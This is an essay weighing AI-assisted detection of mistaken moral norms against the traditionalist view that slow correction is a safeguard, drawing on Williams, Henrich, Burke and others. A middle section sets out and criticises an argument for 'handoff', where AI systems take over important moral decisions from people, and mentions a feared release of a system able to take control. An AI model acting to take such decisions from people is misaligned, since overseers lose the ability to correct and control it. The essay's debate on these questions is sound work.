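# AI as a Means of Detecting Moral Errors Sooner, and the Costs of Slow Correction

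## Moral error, its detection and its correction

A moral error is a norm or practice that most of a society accepts and that is seriously wrong. Slavery is the standard example. For most of recorded history, slave owners and many people who owned no slaves took the institution for granted, and almost everyone now agrees that they were wrong. Philosophers who study moral progress ask how societies notice such errors and what it takes to end them. A new question is how AI systems that can discuss right and wrong will affect the speed of moral change and a society's chances of catching its own mistakes.

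Traditionalists hold that long-lived norms deserve a presumption in their favour and should change slowly. They worry that AI could shift a society's morals faster than the society can notice that it has gone wrong. Littlejohn, in *Society is Not Software*, a conservative essay on technology policy, argues that a new technology soon remakes the society around it, that nobody can then simply remove it, and that the burden of proof therefore lies with the innovator. The reply is that AI could also help a society notice its errors sooner. An AI system might gather scattered evidence of harm, work out the effects of a different norm, and help dissenters (people who publicly reject a norm that most of the society accepts) get a hearing. On this view, slow correction also does harm, as the long delay in abolishing slavery shows.

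There is some evidence that AI can change people's moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from fixed duties and one that reasoned from the best overall outcome. They had 124 people each discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. The two groups had not differed a week earlier. Right after the conversations, they differed by 0.9 to 1 standard deviation, each closer to its own chatbot's principles, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.5 to 0.7. The sample is small, and changing people's answers to dilemmas is different from changing a society's norms. Both chatbots persuaded people, though they used different principles, so their success evidently did not depend on which principle is correct.

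AI might equally slow moral change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and, at each step, closes a fraction λ of the gap between the estimate and the user's actual values. The user's values drift towards that estimate with strength α, and towards whatever values suit current conditions with strength w. If conditions move at a steady speed v and all users are alike, the users' values lag behind by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). Without the assistant's pull, the lag is v/w. The lag doubles when the pull is as strong as the assistant's learning rate (α = λ), and it becomes many times longer when the pull is strong and the estimate updates slowly. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. Their model measures how well values fit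 their surroundings, not whether the values are right, but it gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind the traditionalist worry, that AI must speed up moral change.

### What makes a norm an error

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. For them, a moral error is a false moral belief that a society shares and acts on. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), realists think people find these errors by testing moral hypotheses against evidence of harm, rights and other relevant considerations.

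In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) reserves "moral catastrophe" for wrongdoing that is grave (nearer to death or slavery than to insult), large in scale, and widely shared, so that it also implicates people who bought slave-made goods or failed to object. The false belief behind it may be moral or factual. One antisemite might have favoured genocide as a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and another because he believed in a Jewish conspiracy against civilisation, but Williams regards them as engaged in the same project. A society with decent principles can therefore still be in grave moral error because it has the facts wrong.

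Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think and feel. Williams concludes that they have nothing objective to be wrong about. Many anti-realists would disagree, and *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) sets out the best-known alternative, from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Blackburn holds that a moral judgement expresses an attitude such as disapproval. A person can still doubt her own judgements, because she admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, knows that she may fall short in them, and can suspect that she would abandon some opinion if she improved. This explains what it is to suspect an error but does not define error itself. The account adapts easily to societies, however, if a moral error is taken to be a norm that people would reject if they were informed, consistent and impartial. Sauer's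 *Moral Teleology* defends an entire theory of moral progress without assuming mind-independent moral facts.

The realist and anti-realist accounts differ in one case, which is the subject of Andy Egan's article *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*. It concerns judgements that would survive every change their holder regards as an improvement. The stock example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who thinks that torturing people is the thing to do and would not change his mind after any reflection he would welcome. Everyone else can call Caligula mistaken. Yet if a mistaken judgement is one that improvement would change, nobody can coherently suspect *herself* of being stuck as Caligula is, and claiming immunity from a failing to which other people are liable looks smug. Blackburn replied that the test is whether a change really is an improvement, whatever the holder thinks of it. Bex-Priestley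 agrees with Egan about the immunity but thinks that it does no damage.

The practical consequences for a society are much the same whether moral realists or anti-realists are right. If people hold a norm so firmly that they would count nothing as evidence against it, more information will not change their minds, whether it comes from an AI system or elsewhere. Better detection can only help with norms that people would reject by their own standards of good judgement once they saw the facts and followed the argument. Anti-realists count those norms as errors by definition, most realists would count them as errors on the evidence, and both can look for them by the same methods.

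### From harm to correction

Williams divides the work of ending a moral catastrophe into recognising the wrong and implementing the change. A finer division helps to locate the hold-ups:

1. A practice harms someone.
2. Someone records the harm in a form that other people can check.
3. Someone argues that the harm makes the practice wrong, and not merely sad or unavoidable.
4. The argument gets a hearing from people who did not already agree with it.
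5. It moves people who have the power to change the practice.
6. They change the law.
7. Officials and courts enforce the law until the practice stops.

Steps 2 to 4 make up *detection*, which means establishing that a norm is a moral error, using evidence and arguments that others can examine. A private conviction, however sound, does not count. Steps 5 to 7 lead to *correction*, the end of the practice in law and in daily life. *Delay* is the time from the first sustained public argument against the practice to its correction.

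Each step can fail separately. Recording a harm may require a word for it. Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, gives the example of "sexual harassment", a concept that let people recognise an injustice they suffered and explain it to others. The relevant knowledge can also be divided among people. In an example from Williams, a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to build a net that spares them. Dolphins benefit only once somebody combines what the three know and the conclusion reaches the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them.

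A hypothetical case shows how the delays add up. Suppose care homes in some country begin locking residents with dementia in their rooms at night. People consider this kind because it prevents falls. Some residents go thirsty, some panic, and a few die in fires. Night staff record all this, but each home keeps its own log and nobody reads more than one. In year 10, a nurse obtains forty logs, counts the deaths, and begins a public campaign, arguing that nobody may lock up an adult for other people's convenience. Newspapers ignore her until year 14, when a medical society checks her figures and finds no errors. The owners reply that leaving the doors unlocked would require twice as many night staff, and a minister who needs their goodwill postpones the matter for ten years. Parliament bans the practice in year 25, but inspectors rarely visit, and the last home doesn't stop until year 31.

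Detection took four years of the 21-year delay, and persuading the minister, passing the law and enforcing it took the other 17. The ten years before the campaign do not count towards the delay, although the residents suffered during those years too. Suppose an AI system had read every log as it came in and the nurse had begun her campaign in year 2. If all the later steps had kept their pace, the practice would have ended in year 23, eight years sooner. If the minister would have held out until year 24 regardless, the residents would have gained nothing, and the delay would have grown to 29 years. A longer delay may therefore simply mean that a society started arguing about an error earlier, not that it has become worse at correcting its errors.

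### Misses and false alarms

In the cases so far, the criticized norm was wrong. But critics also attack sound norms. When a society must decide whether to keep a norm without knowing if it is sound, four outcomes are possible.

| | The norm is wrong | The norm is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The society judges it wrong** | A moral error found | False alarm |
| **The society keeps it** | Miss | A good norm kept |

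A *miss* is keeping a norm that is wrong, whether nobody has noticed the error or some people have noticed but the practice continues, as it did in the care homes after year 14. A *false alarm* is judging a sound norm to be wrong.

Williams gives a reason to think that every society is making at least one serious moral error it has not noticed. Take fifteen independent questions, such as whether a country's prisons or its treatment of the world's poor are catastrophically wrong, and suppose that someone is 95 per cent confident of the comfortable answer to each. The chance that all fifteen answers are right is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. The figures are illustrative, and the calculation does not show which answer is wrong. A society also cannot always reduce the risk by leaning to one side. Williams sees no morally safe option on questions such as foreign intervention,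 where a country may be fighting too many wars or failing to rescue people it ought to rescue.

A society that becomes more sensitive to signs of harm can catch more wrong norms, but it can also condemn more sound ones, because sound norms hurt people too. Students fail examinations, quarantines separate families, and the resulting complaints can look much like those that a real injustice produces. Imagine 1,000 norms, of which 50 are wrong. A society that demands strong evidence before it condemns a norm might catch 20 of the 50 and wrongly condemn 10 of the 950 sound ones. If it accepts weaker evidence, it might catch 40 but wrongly condemn 95. The share of its condemnations that are correct would then fall from two in three to fewer than one in three. Because sound norms far outnumber wrong ones in this example, a small rise in the rate of false alarms is enough to add more wrongful condemnations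 than correct ones.

Evidence that better separates injustice from ordinary hardship could let the society catch 40 wrong norms and still condemn only 10 sound ones. But improving the evidence is harder than lowering the threshold for condemning a norm, so extra sensitivity usually brings extra false alarms. An AI system that merely finds more complaints and brings them to the public faster lowers the threshold, while one that can show what the complaints have in common, and what happened to people who lived under a different rule, improves the evidence. Telling which has happened will be harder than it would be with a smoke detector, because nobody has a list of the wrong norms to check the alarms against.

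Whereas a false alarm is a mistake of judgement, *premature reform* is a mistake of action. It is a change of norm made before the evidence or the institutions could support it, and later regretted or reversed. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. The United States prohibited alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933. One can think the prohibitionists were right about the harm drink did and still regret the reform. Williams objects in particular that Congress put the ban itself into the constitution instead of giving itself the power to legislate on alcohol. Later majorities, who had seen the results, then needed another amendment to end the ban.

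### Where the positions part

Some argue that AI could detect mistaken norms sooner, and that earlier detection would be very valuable because these norms do harm until they are corrected. Traditionalists answer that slow correction is a safeguard, because it allows time to expose false alarms before a society abandons norms that work. Others object that bad norms persist because of power rather than ignorance, so a vested interest (a group that gains from a practice and has the means to defend it) can hold out against any amount of new evidence.

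Much of the disagreement is historical and concerns which of the seven steps took the most time in societies that did end a grave wrong. Some of it is about whether AI systems can tell injustice from hardship better than people do or would only raise more alarms, and whether they would be more useful to dissenters or to their opponents. The rest is about how the harm that a wrong norm does in its last decades compares with the harm of reforms that a society comes to regret, and how much of either can be undone.

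## The case that AI could find mistaken norms sooner

The case for using AI to find moral errors comes down to five claims.

1. Almost every society has accepted some practice that was gravely wrong, and present societies are probably no exception.
2. Such practices last partly because people lack evidence of the harm, fail to notice that their principles conflict, and never hear the best objections.
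3. AI systems can gather the evidence, work out what a different norm would lead to, point out the conflicts, and help the objectors get a hearing.
4. With AI, a society could therefore detect some of its errors sooner than it otherwise would.
5. Earlier detection tends to bring earlier correction, which spares people the harm of the years in between.

A supporter can grant that many slave owners defended slavery because it was profitable. The argument still works if ignorance explains some of the delay, and if people with power don't hold out until the same date even when an error is found sooner, as the minister in the care-home example might have done. The AI can be wrong about some norms, as long as it finds enough real errors to outweigh the harm its false alarms do.

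### Why present societies are probably in error

Williams has two arguments that present societies are in grave moral error. One is an induction from history. Past societies discriminated by race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars, and routinely tortured prisoners, and Williams doubts that there were many exceptions, if any. Many who did these things sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. People today can likewise see how much their morals have improved, but not how much they still need to improve.

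Correcting many old errors doesn't show that the present generation has none left. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right, but expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, and Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. The induction from past errors to present ones also holds even though it relies on present values, which may be wrong. If those values are sound, the record of past error stands, and if they aren't, present societies are already in error. A stronger objection is that the errors may have been shrinking, so that whatever remains is less grave than slavery, and history alone can't rule that out.

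The calculation with fifteen questions, which gave a 54 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic error, uses Williams's disjunctive argument. If someone instead suspects twenty current practices and gives each suspicion an independent 5 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right rises to 64 per cent.

The suspicions may well not be independent, and the answer then varies a great deal.

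| How the twenty suspicions depend on one another | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| All twenty stand or fall together | 5% |
| Four groups of five, each group standing or falling together | 19% |
| A shared doubt about the society's moral judgement | 52% |
| Independent | 64% |
| Ten pairs of rivals, with at most one right in each pair | 65% |
| All twenty exclude one another | 100% |

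Suspicions form groups because several can depend on the same question. Farming, fishing and animal experiments, for example, might all be wrong because animal suffering matters more than people think. In the row about shared doubt, the person thinks her society's moral judgement is equally likely to be good or poor. Each suspicion has a 1 per cent chance of being right if that judgement is good and a 9 per cent chance if it is poor. Each still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one is right falls to 52 per cent.

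Williams calls the fifteen-question estimate conservative, partly because some errors exclude each other, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But grouping the errors into mutually exclusive pairs raises the total only from 64 to 65 per cent, while shared causes can lower it a lot. The total also depends on the probability assigned to each error. If each of twenty independent suspicions has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the total is 18 per cent. The argument shows that someone can be reasonably confident in each practice separately and still have poor grounds for confidence in all of them together. It does not show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, because nobody can measure these probabilities.

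### The practices under suspicion

Williams looks for wrongs comparable to seriously victimising about a million people a year. One candidate is the treatment of food animals, since Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, killing those pigs is as wrong as killing a million people. Prisons are another candidate. Williams roughly calculates from 2012 data that at least one and a half million American prisoners would be free if the country's incarceration rate were as low as that of Britain, Canada or Mexico. Williams also mentions the billion or more desperately poor or horribly oppressed people whom rich countries could help much more than they do.

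American norms about abortion could be catastrophically wrong in either of two opposite directions. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has been tolerating about a million killings a year. If a fetus has no moral standing, American culture may be pressing about a million women a year to derail their lives for a duty that does not exist.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) adds two more possible moral errors. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, an AI governance think tank.) One is that most people have never considered the suffering of wild animals a moral problem, though wild animals make up almost all sentient beings. The other, which lies mostly in the future, is that people might create enormous numbers of digital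 minds (conscious beings that run on computers) and neglect their interests.

There may also be errors that nobody has raised. As an example of an idea few readers will have met, Williams raises the possibility that one half of each human brain contains a second consciousness, which takes orders from the other half and cannot complain.

AI could help with some of these suspicions more than others. Better evidence could change the debate over how conscious pigs are or how much crime long prison sentences prevent. People who disagree about abortion often accept the same facts about fetal development, so more facts would probably do little to resolve their disagreement, and an AI system could help only by improving the arguments.

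### What Williams would do about it

A society that does not know which of its practices is the catastrophe cannot just stop it. It could guard against each possibility, as someone unsure about the moral status of animals might give up meat. But money spent on one precaution is not available for another, and nobody can guard against a wrong that nobody has thought of. Williams therefore wants societies to prepare for moral error in general.

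Williams thinks that to recognise errors sooner, societies need faster intellectual progress, in science as well as ethics, and better ways of getting good ideas from experts to voters and legislators. Williams considers this as urgent as a war and would contemplate serious sacrifices if they worked, such as lower living standards to pay for research, and less privacy so that researchers could collect more social and psychological data. Williams admits that some of those measures might themselves turn out to be errors.

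Once people have recognised an error, a flexible society can end it faster. Williams recommends saving money for the costs of change and for compensating victims, much as countries stockpile supplies for a war. Laws should also be easy to revise. The Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify, would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked any later amendment allowing it to. Williams prefers sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it.

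Williams, writing in 2015, did not discuss AI. Cheap AI systems could now do much of the intellectual work that Williams thought might require a society to make sacrifices. But they would not make the society's laws or institutions more flexible, and AI assistants that hold people to their old values, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, would make the society less flexible.

### From checking a judgement to making the decision

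Proposals for using AI differ mainly in how much they leave to people. In the most cautious, the AI checks whether people are applying their own values well. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with a transplant surgeon who had only minutes, at three in the morning, to choose which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Most people agree that ignorance, confusion and bias spoil other people's moral judgements. An AI that corrects for these faults would therefore be applying a standard people already accept.

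To build an AI that predicts moral judgements about who should get a kidney, the researchers ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should affect the choice and which should not. They then describe pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as a younger patient and one who has waited longer, and record whom each participant would choose or whether they would rather flip a coin. A machine-learning model learns to predict each person's choices. The researchers can estimate the effect of ignorance by giving some participants more information than others, look for confusion by changing how many features people have to consider, and reduce bias by leaving out features such as race. Before operating, a surgeon could consult a prediction of what she would choose if she were better informed, less confused and less biased. If it differed from her first choice, she would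 have a reason to think again, but the decision would still be hers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had only preliminary survey results and had not tested all of these corrections.

This method is better suited to catching an individual's lapses than a whole society's mistaken norm. Most participants said that race should not affect who gets a kidney, so the model would ignore it. In a society where most people thought race was relevant, a model built from the same survey would include it. The correction for ignorance could still reveal an error if the norm rested on false factual beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg took the idea for this correction from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that most Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

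An *AI moral adviser* is a system that informs or challenges people's moral judgements but leaves the decision to them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare several designs. In one, from Savulescu and Maslen, the user ranks her values, and the adviser recommends what they imply. It also warns her when her physical state, mood or surroundings might be impairing her judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu later proposed letting users choose a moral framework within limits that experts set to prevent immoral advice. Landes and colleagues object that such advisers help only people whose values are already right. A slave owner could have entered his values and learned to apply them more consistently. They favour a Socratic adviser, which questions its users instead of telling them what to do.

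Other tools would help the specialists who look for errors in moral arguments. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, compare the possible effect of AI on philosophy with that of writing. Some of the tools they describe would find and summarise relevant work, simulate an opponent, or translate arguments into formal logic. The tools most relevant to moral error would connect thousands of propositions and work out which ones conflict. Suppose a society believes that nobody should suffer for a parent's misconduct, but bars children born outside marriage from inheriting. The two norms appear in different books, and few people think of both at once. A tool that put them side by side would show that at least one has to change, although not which. Clay and Ontiveros define philosophical progress as an increase in what philosophers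 know or how close they are to knowing it, and progress in this sense doesn't correct a norm until the rest of society hears the result and acts on it.

### Handing over the decision

Bentham's Bulldog goes much further and argues for *handoff*, letting AI systems make important moral decisions themselves. He expects future AIs to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle very rapid change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, but conclude that people cannot always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems.

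His best argument for handoff over advice is that people ignore moral advice they dislike. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. If an AI system reported that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, most people would probably ignore it. The errors that remain after good advice will also tend to be those people least want to correct. This is a serious problem for the claim that earlier detection tends to bring earlier correction. Handoff avoids it by giving the system that finds an error the power to end it without having to persuade a minister.

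The AIs he has in mind would not copy present values, which he thinks would be like letting the ancient Egyptians fix everyone's morals for good. They would look for the true morality and follow it. If there is none, they would act on a compromise, with moral theories holding seats in a kind of parliament according to how many people would accept each theory after careful reflection. He guesses that a future without such guidance would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise, and the compromise less than a tenth of the best possible future. He sets six conditions:

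- There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from their conduct when they could misbehave or from study of their internal workings.
- They are good at philosophy and sometimes hold moral views that people do not.
- They remain willing to revise their values.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more intelligent than people before they make most of them.
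- They have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and then advised people on the highest-stakes decisions for a time.

He thinks current AIs do not have stable enough preferences. Skill at philosophy may be the hardest condition to check. He suggests checking this skill with benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers, but philosophers who share their society's errors would mark an AI down for rejecting those errors. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that people generally cannot verify answers to philosophical questions, and calls success reasonably likely but not guaranteed.

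He also suggests acting only when AIs from several companies agree on a plan, so that no one company can seize power. Their agreement would be strong evidence that the plan was right only if their mistakes were independent, and AIs trained on much the same texts may make the same mistakes. Williams's arithmetic also applies to AIs. An AI with a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of twenty independent questions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong. An early handoff would therefore have to be reversible, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal procedure for people to take back control.

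### Deference and the loss of skill

Critics expect that relying on AI moral advisers would weaken people's moral judgement, much as always navigating by satellite tends to weaken their sense of direction. Someone who knows only an adviser's verdict that a practice is wrong cannot explain why to anyone else, and may not recognise the same wrong in a new form. A society of such people would have fewer dissenters, and so would be less likely to notice the adviser's mistakes. Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that moral progress has usually depended on a minority winning over the majority, and that people who take their moral questions to a machine may stop listening to that minority.

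Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply briefly that these dangers are overblown, that designers can reduce them, and that fewer moral mistakes would be worth the remaining harm. Landes and colleagues give a fuller answer. One person can tell another that it is raining, or can point to the window so that the other sees the rain herself. Landes and colleagues want advisers to work in the second way, for example by asking a diner why she might choose the vegan pizza over the steak. Such an adviser does not have to be reliable. In one of their examples, a colleague's running joke about bad statistics prompts a biologist to find a real mistake in her draft. But the user has to think the question is worth her time, and thinking about it is tiring. Many users may prefer a rival product that simply gives a verdict.

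### Disenfranchisement

One possible objection to handoff is that, as under a benevolent dictator, people would no longer make most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog has several replies. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives, and few people object to children being unable to vote. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. And if digital minds come to vastly outnumber humans, keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than handoff would. Giving digital minds the vote might then be the simplest route to handoff. A podcast from Forethought also considers elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude".

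The comparisons with representatives and children are weak, because voters can dismiss a representative and children grow up. The argument about digital minds is better, but it holds only if such minds are conscious and numerous, which nobody yet knows. Voting is also one way people report that a policy is hurting them. An AI government would need another way to learn of such harm, and a legal right to take back control would be of little use if the AIs also ran the courts.

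### Whose morality the AI follows

Kenward and Sinclair see a dilemma for anyone who builds a moral machine. If its makers give it the values most people hold, it will tend to entrench them. If they give it more progressive values, a handful of engineers will have chosen those values without democratic authority, and users may reject the machine's advice as they often reject advice from human do-gooders. An AI adviser can avoid part of the dilemma by starting from the user's own standards and giving reasons she can examine. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots changed people's moral answers for at least two weeks, so the prediction that users will resist now looks too strong. Those conversations were about other people's dilemmas, however, and people may resist more when following the advice would mean giving something up.

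Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, fears that the theory will be utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. He argues that people with utilitarian sympathies have great influence at the leading AI companies, and cites Adelstein's essay as a sign of where this could lead. If the public voted to keep humans in charge, employees who thought this would deprive future AIs of too much happiness might still release a system that could take control, even at some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks considers it profoundly undemocratic to guide AI by a theory that most people reject. He wants AIs to follow commonsense morality, and suggests a theory called Eigenism, in which people care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely they are connected.

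Adelstein's essay does not make utilitarianism a condition of handoff, and his parliament would include other theories. But his estimate of the stakes comes largely from adding up the welfare of immense numbers of possible digital minds, so Hendrycks has some reason to worry. Still, commonsense morality is a poor safeguard against moral error. In 1700 it accepted slavery in much of the world, and a slave owner who cared about people in proportion to his connection with them could have put his family far ahead of the people he owned. An AI that never departed from common sense could notice contradictions in it, but could not report that almost everyone was wrong about something they agreed on. Hendrycks's objection is strongest against handoff, because people can hear an AI adviser's unpopular conclusion, examine the reasons and refuse to act on it.

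## The case that slow correction is a safeguard

If an AI adviser condemns a long-standing norm and nobody can find a flaw in the adviser's reasoning, a traditionalist may still advise waiting. The norm may do some good that nobody alive can explain, in which case the lack of an argument for it proves little. Waiting gives people time to discover what the norm does while they still have it.

### Knowledge that nobody can state

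Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, gave this view its classic form in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He suspected that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". In a passage reprinted as *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he praised thinkers who look for the "latent wisdom" in general prejudices instead of rejecting them. By "prejudice" he meant an inherited judgement that people have not reasoned out for themselves. He also called society a contract that the living cannot dissolve at will, because it binds them to the dead and the unborn.

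The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how a practice can contain knowledge that no single person has. His best-known example, from the 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, is the price of tin. If a mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. No planner could collect everything the price reflects. Hayek later applied similar reasoning to moral and legal rules. He thought that groups whose rules happened to work grew and attracted imitators, so the rules spread without anyone understanding their effects. He denied being a conservative and allowed people to challenge any particular rule, but he wanted them to judge it by their society's other rules rather than design a morality from scratch.

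The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott objected to what he called Rationalism in politics. As Falck summarises in *Romanticism in Politics*, he distinguished technical knowledge, which a person can learn from a book or a correspondence course, from practical knowledge, which a person can acquire only by spending time with someone who has it. A recipe is technical knowledge, while a cook's sense of when the sauce is about to burn is practical. The Rationalist, whom *Partisan Review* (1957) calls "the man of the book", believes only in technical knowledge. Oakeshott also thought a science of human affairs was possible but would have little practical use. According to The National Interest's *A Skeptical Conservative*, he expected it to yield only statistical regularities, aggregates and knowledge of unintended consequences. A reformer could answer that she needs to know about unintended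 consequences.

Burke and Oakeshott would probably have disagreed about large language models. Burke might have considered such a model part of his "general bank" of wisdom, because it learns from the writings of many nations and centuries. Oakeshott would have seen it as the most extreme case yet of relying on book learning. He seems to have separated book learning too sharply from practical knowledge, since language models have learned from text a good deal that no manual states, such as how to phrase a condolence, though they cannot learn from text what nobody ever wrote down.

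The rule that reformers hear most often comes from *The Thing*, by the English writer G. K. Chesterton (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think. Once he can say what the fence is for, he may be allowed to destroy it. The rule therefore requires understanding before removal, but does not protect old fences as such. However, if people search honestly and never find the purpose, the rule taken literally would keep the fence standing for ever.

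### Why people soak cassava

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the modern version of the argument in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, which the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes at length. His main example is cassava, a starchy root that feeds people where little else grows. Bitter varieties release cyanide when eaten. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

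Suppose a Tukanoan mother tries only boiling the roots, to find out which steps she needs. The bitterness goes, nobody vomits, and she has more time for her children. But boiling leaves some of the poison, and years later her family develops goitres, nerve damage or paralysed legs. She could hardly have foreseen this, because she had rarely if ever seen a case, and the illness comes long after the change. Henrich calls a practice *causally opaque* when the people who follow it cannot easily work out what each step does. He thinks natural selection favoured people who trusted inherited practice over their own judgement. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023), he adds the case of cooks in the Americas who put wood ash in their maize. The ash releases niacin, which prevents the deficiency disease pellagra, but the cooks told interviewers that it was just their custom and not necessary.

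Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, review a disease caused by badly processed cassava, in which a person's legs become permanently weak and stiff, usually within a week. It occurs in poor African villages where people eat little besides bitter cassava and take short cuts in preparing it. Researchers had reported 6,788 cases by 2009, and unofficial reports put the number in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone at 100,000 in 2000. When more than 1,000 people fell ill during a drought in Mozambique in 1981, trained investigators who could see the victims at first suspected a virus and did not immediately connect the illness with food.

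However, konzo is poor evidence that sceptical reasoning is dangerous. The villagers took shortcuts because of drought, failed harvests and the chance to sell the crop, not because they had decided the old steps were superstition. Drought can also make the roots so poisonous that the traditional methods no longer remove enough of the poison, and people who follow them faithfully can still fall ill.

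Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans rely on blind faith. Anyone can notice that the laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, about the two-day wait. She replied that it improves the bread's texture and gives it a sourdough taste, which the Tukanoans like, and that waiting takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin admit that people might have come to like the taste because they were already following the custom. Their objection weakens Henrich's account of why people keep the practice, but it leaves much of the traditionalist argument intact. If the Tukanoans wait for the taste, the wait still protects them from something they don't know about, and a reformer who offered a quicker way to the same flavour might poison them.

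Once scientists knew what the processing was for, they could improve on it. A newer procedure, the wetting method, removes more of the cyanide by treating cassava flour with water. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* records uptake by 30 to 40 per cent of households in two Mozambican villages, and 68 to 94 per cent in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where new cases of konzo appear every year. The Mozambican women had little incentive to use the method in years of normal rain. People evidently adopt a better practice more readily when they can see the harm it prevents.

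### When an AI finds no reason for a norm

If an AI system searches for a norm's purpose and finds none, that is evidence that the norm has no purpose, but the strength of the evidence depends on how good the system is at finding purposes. Let *p* be the share of apparently pointless old norms that do have a purpose, and *d* the chance that the system finds the purpose when there is one. After a failed search, the chance that the norm has a purpose anyway is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If *p* is 80 per cent and *d* is 50 per cent, that chance is still 67 per cent. If *d* is 95 per cent, it falls to 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that traditionalists and reformers need to settle how high *d* is. Henrich's examples suggest that it is low for the norms that matter here, because nobody noticed their purposes.

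Researchers could estimate *d* by describing real practices to an AI system and checking whether it finds the purposes that scientists have already established. They would have to leave out cassava, since the answer is in any current model's training data. The method of search also matters. A system given only interviews with Tukanoan cooks would learn about the taste of the bread, but Dufour and her colleagues found out more by measuring the cyanide after each step. The nearest equivalent for a social norm is to study what happened to people who dropped it, although forecasting the effects of a change in norms has its own limits.

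CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reports that Henrich extends the argument from food to monogamous marriage, a norm that most people in the West accept and few can explain. With his colleagues Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, he has argued that monogamy leaves fewer men without wives and so reduces crime. But moral norms are harder to judge than ways of preparing food. A laboratory can show whether a way of preparing cassava is good because everyone agrees that paralysis is bad, whereas people who agree about what monogamy does may still disagree about whether the norm is fair to those it restricts.

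Explaining a useful practice could sometimes end it. The Naskapi hunters of Labrador chose where to hunt caribou by heating a shoulder blade and reading the cracks as a map. Henrich suggests that this worked by sending them in random directions, so the caribou could not learn to avoid them. Hunters who learned that the cracks don't predict where caribou are would probably go back to their hunches and catch less. An AI adviser could do harm in this way by telling people the truth about their customs. It might avoid that harm by also explaining why choosing at random works and suggesting another way to do it, such as rolling dice.

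Recent religious and conservative statements on AI deal more with authority than with hidden purposes. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. According to the note, only a human being is truly a moral agent, who decides freely and accepts the consequences, and AI should complement human intelligence, not replace it. This position rules out handing moral decisions to machines, however wise they become, but it leaves room for an AI moral adviser. A few months later Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had answered the first industrial revolution with the Church's social teaching, and that AI called for a similar response.

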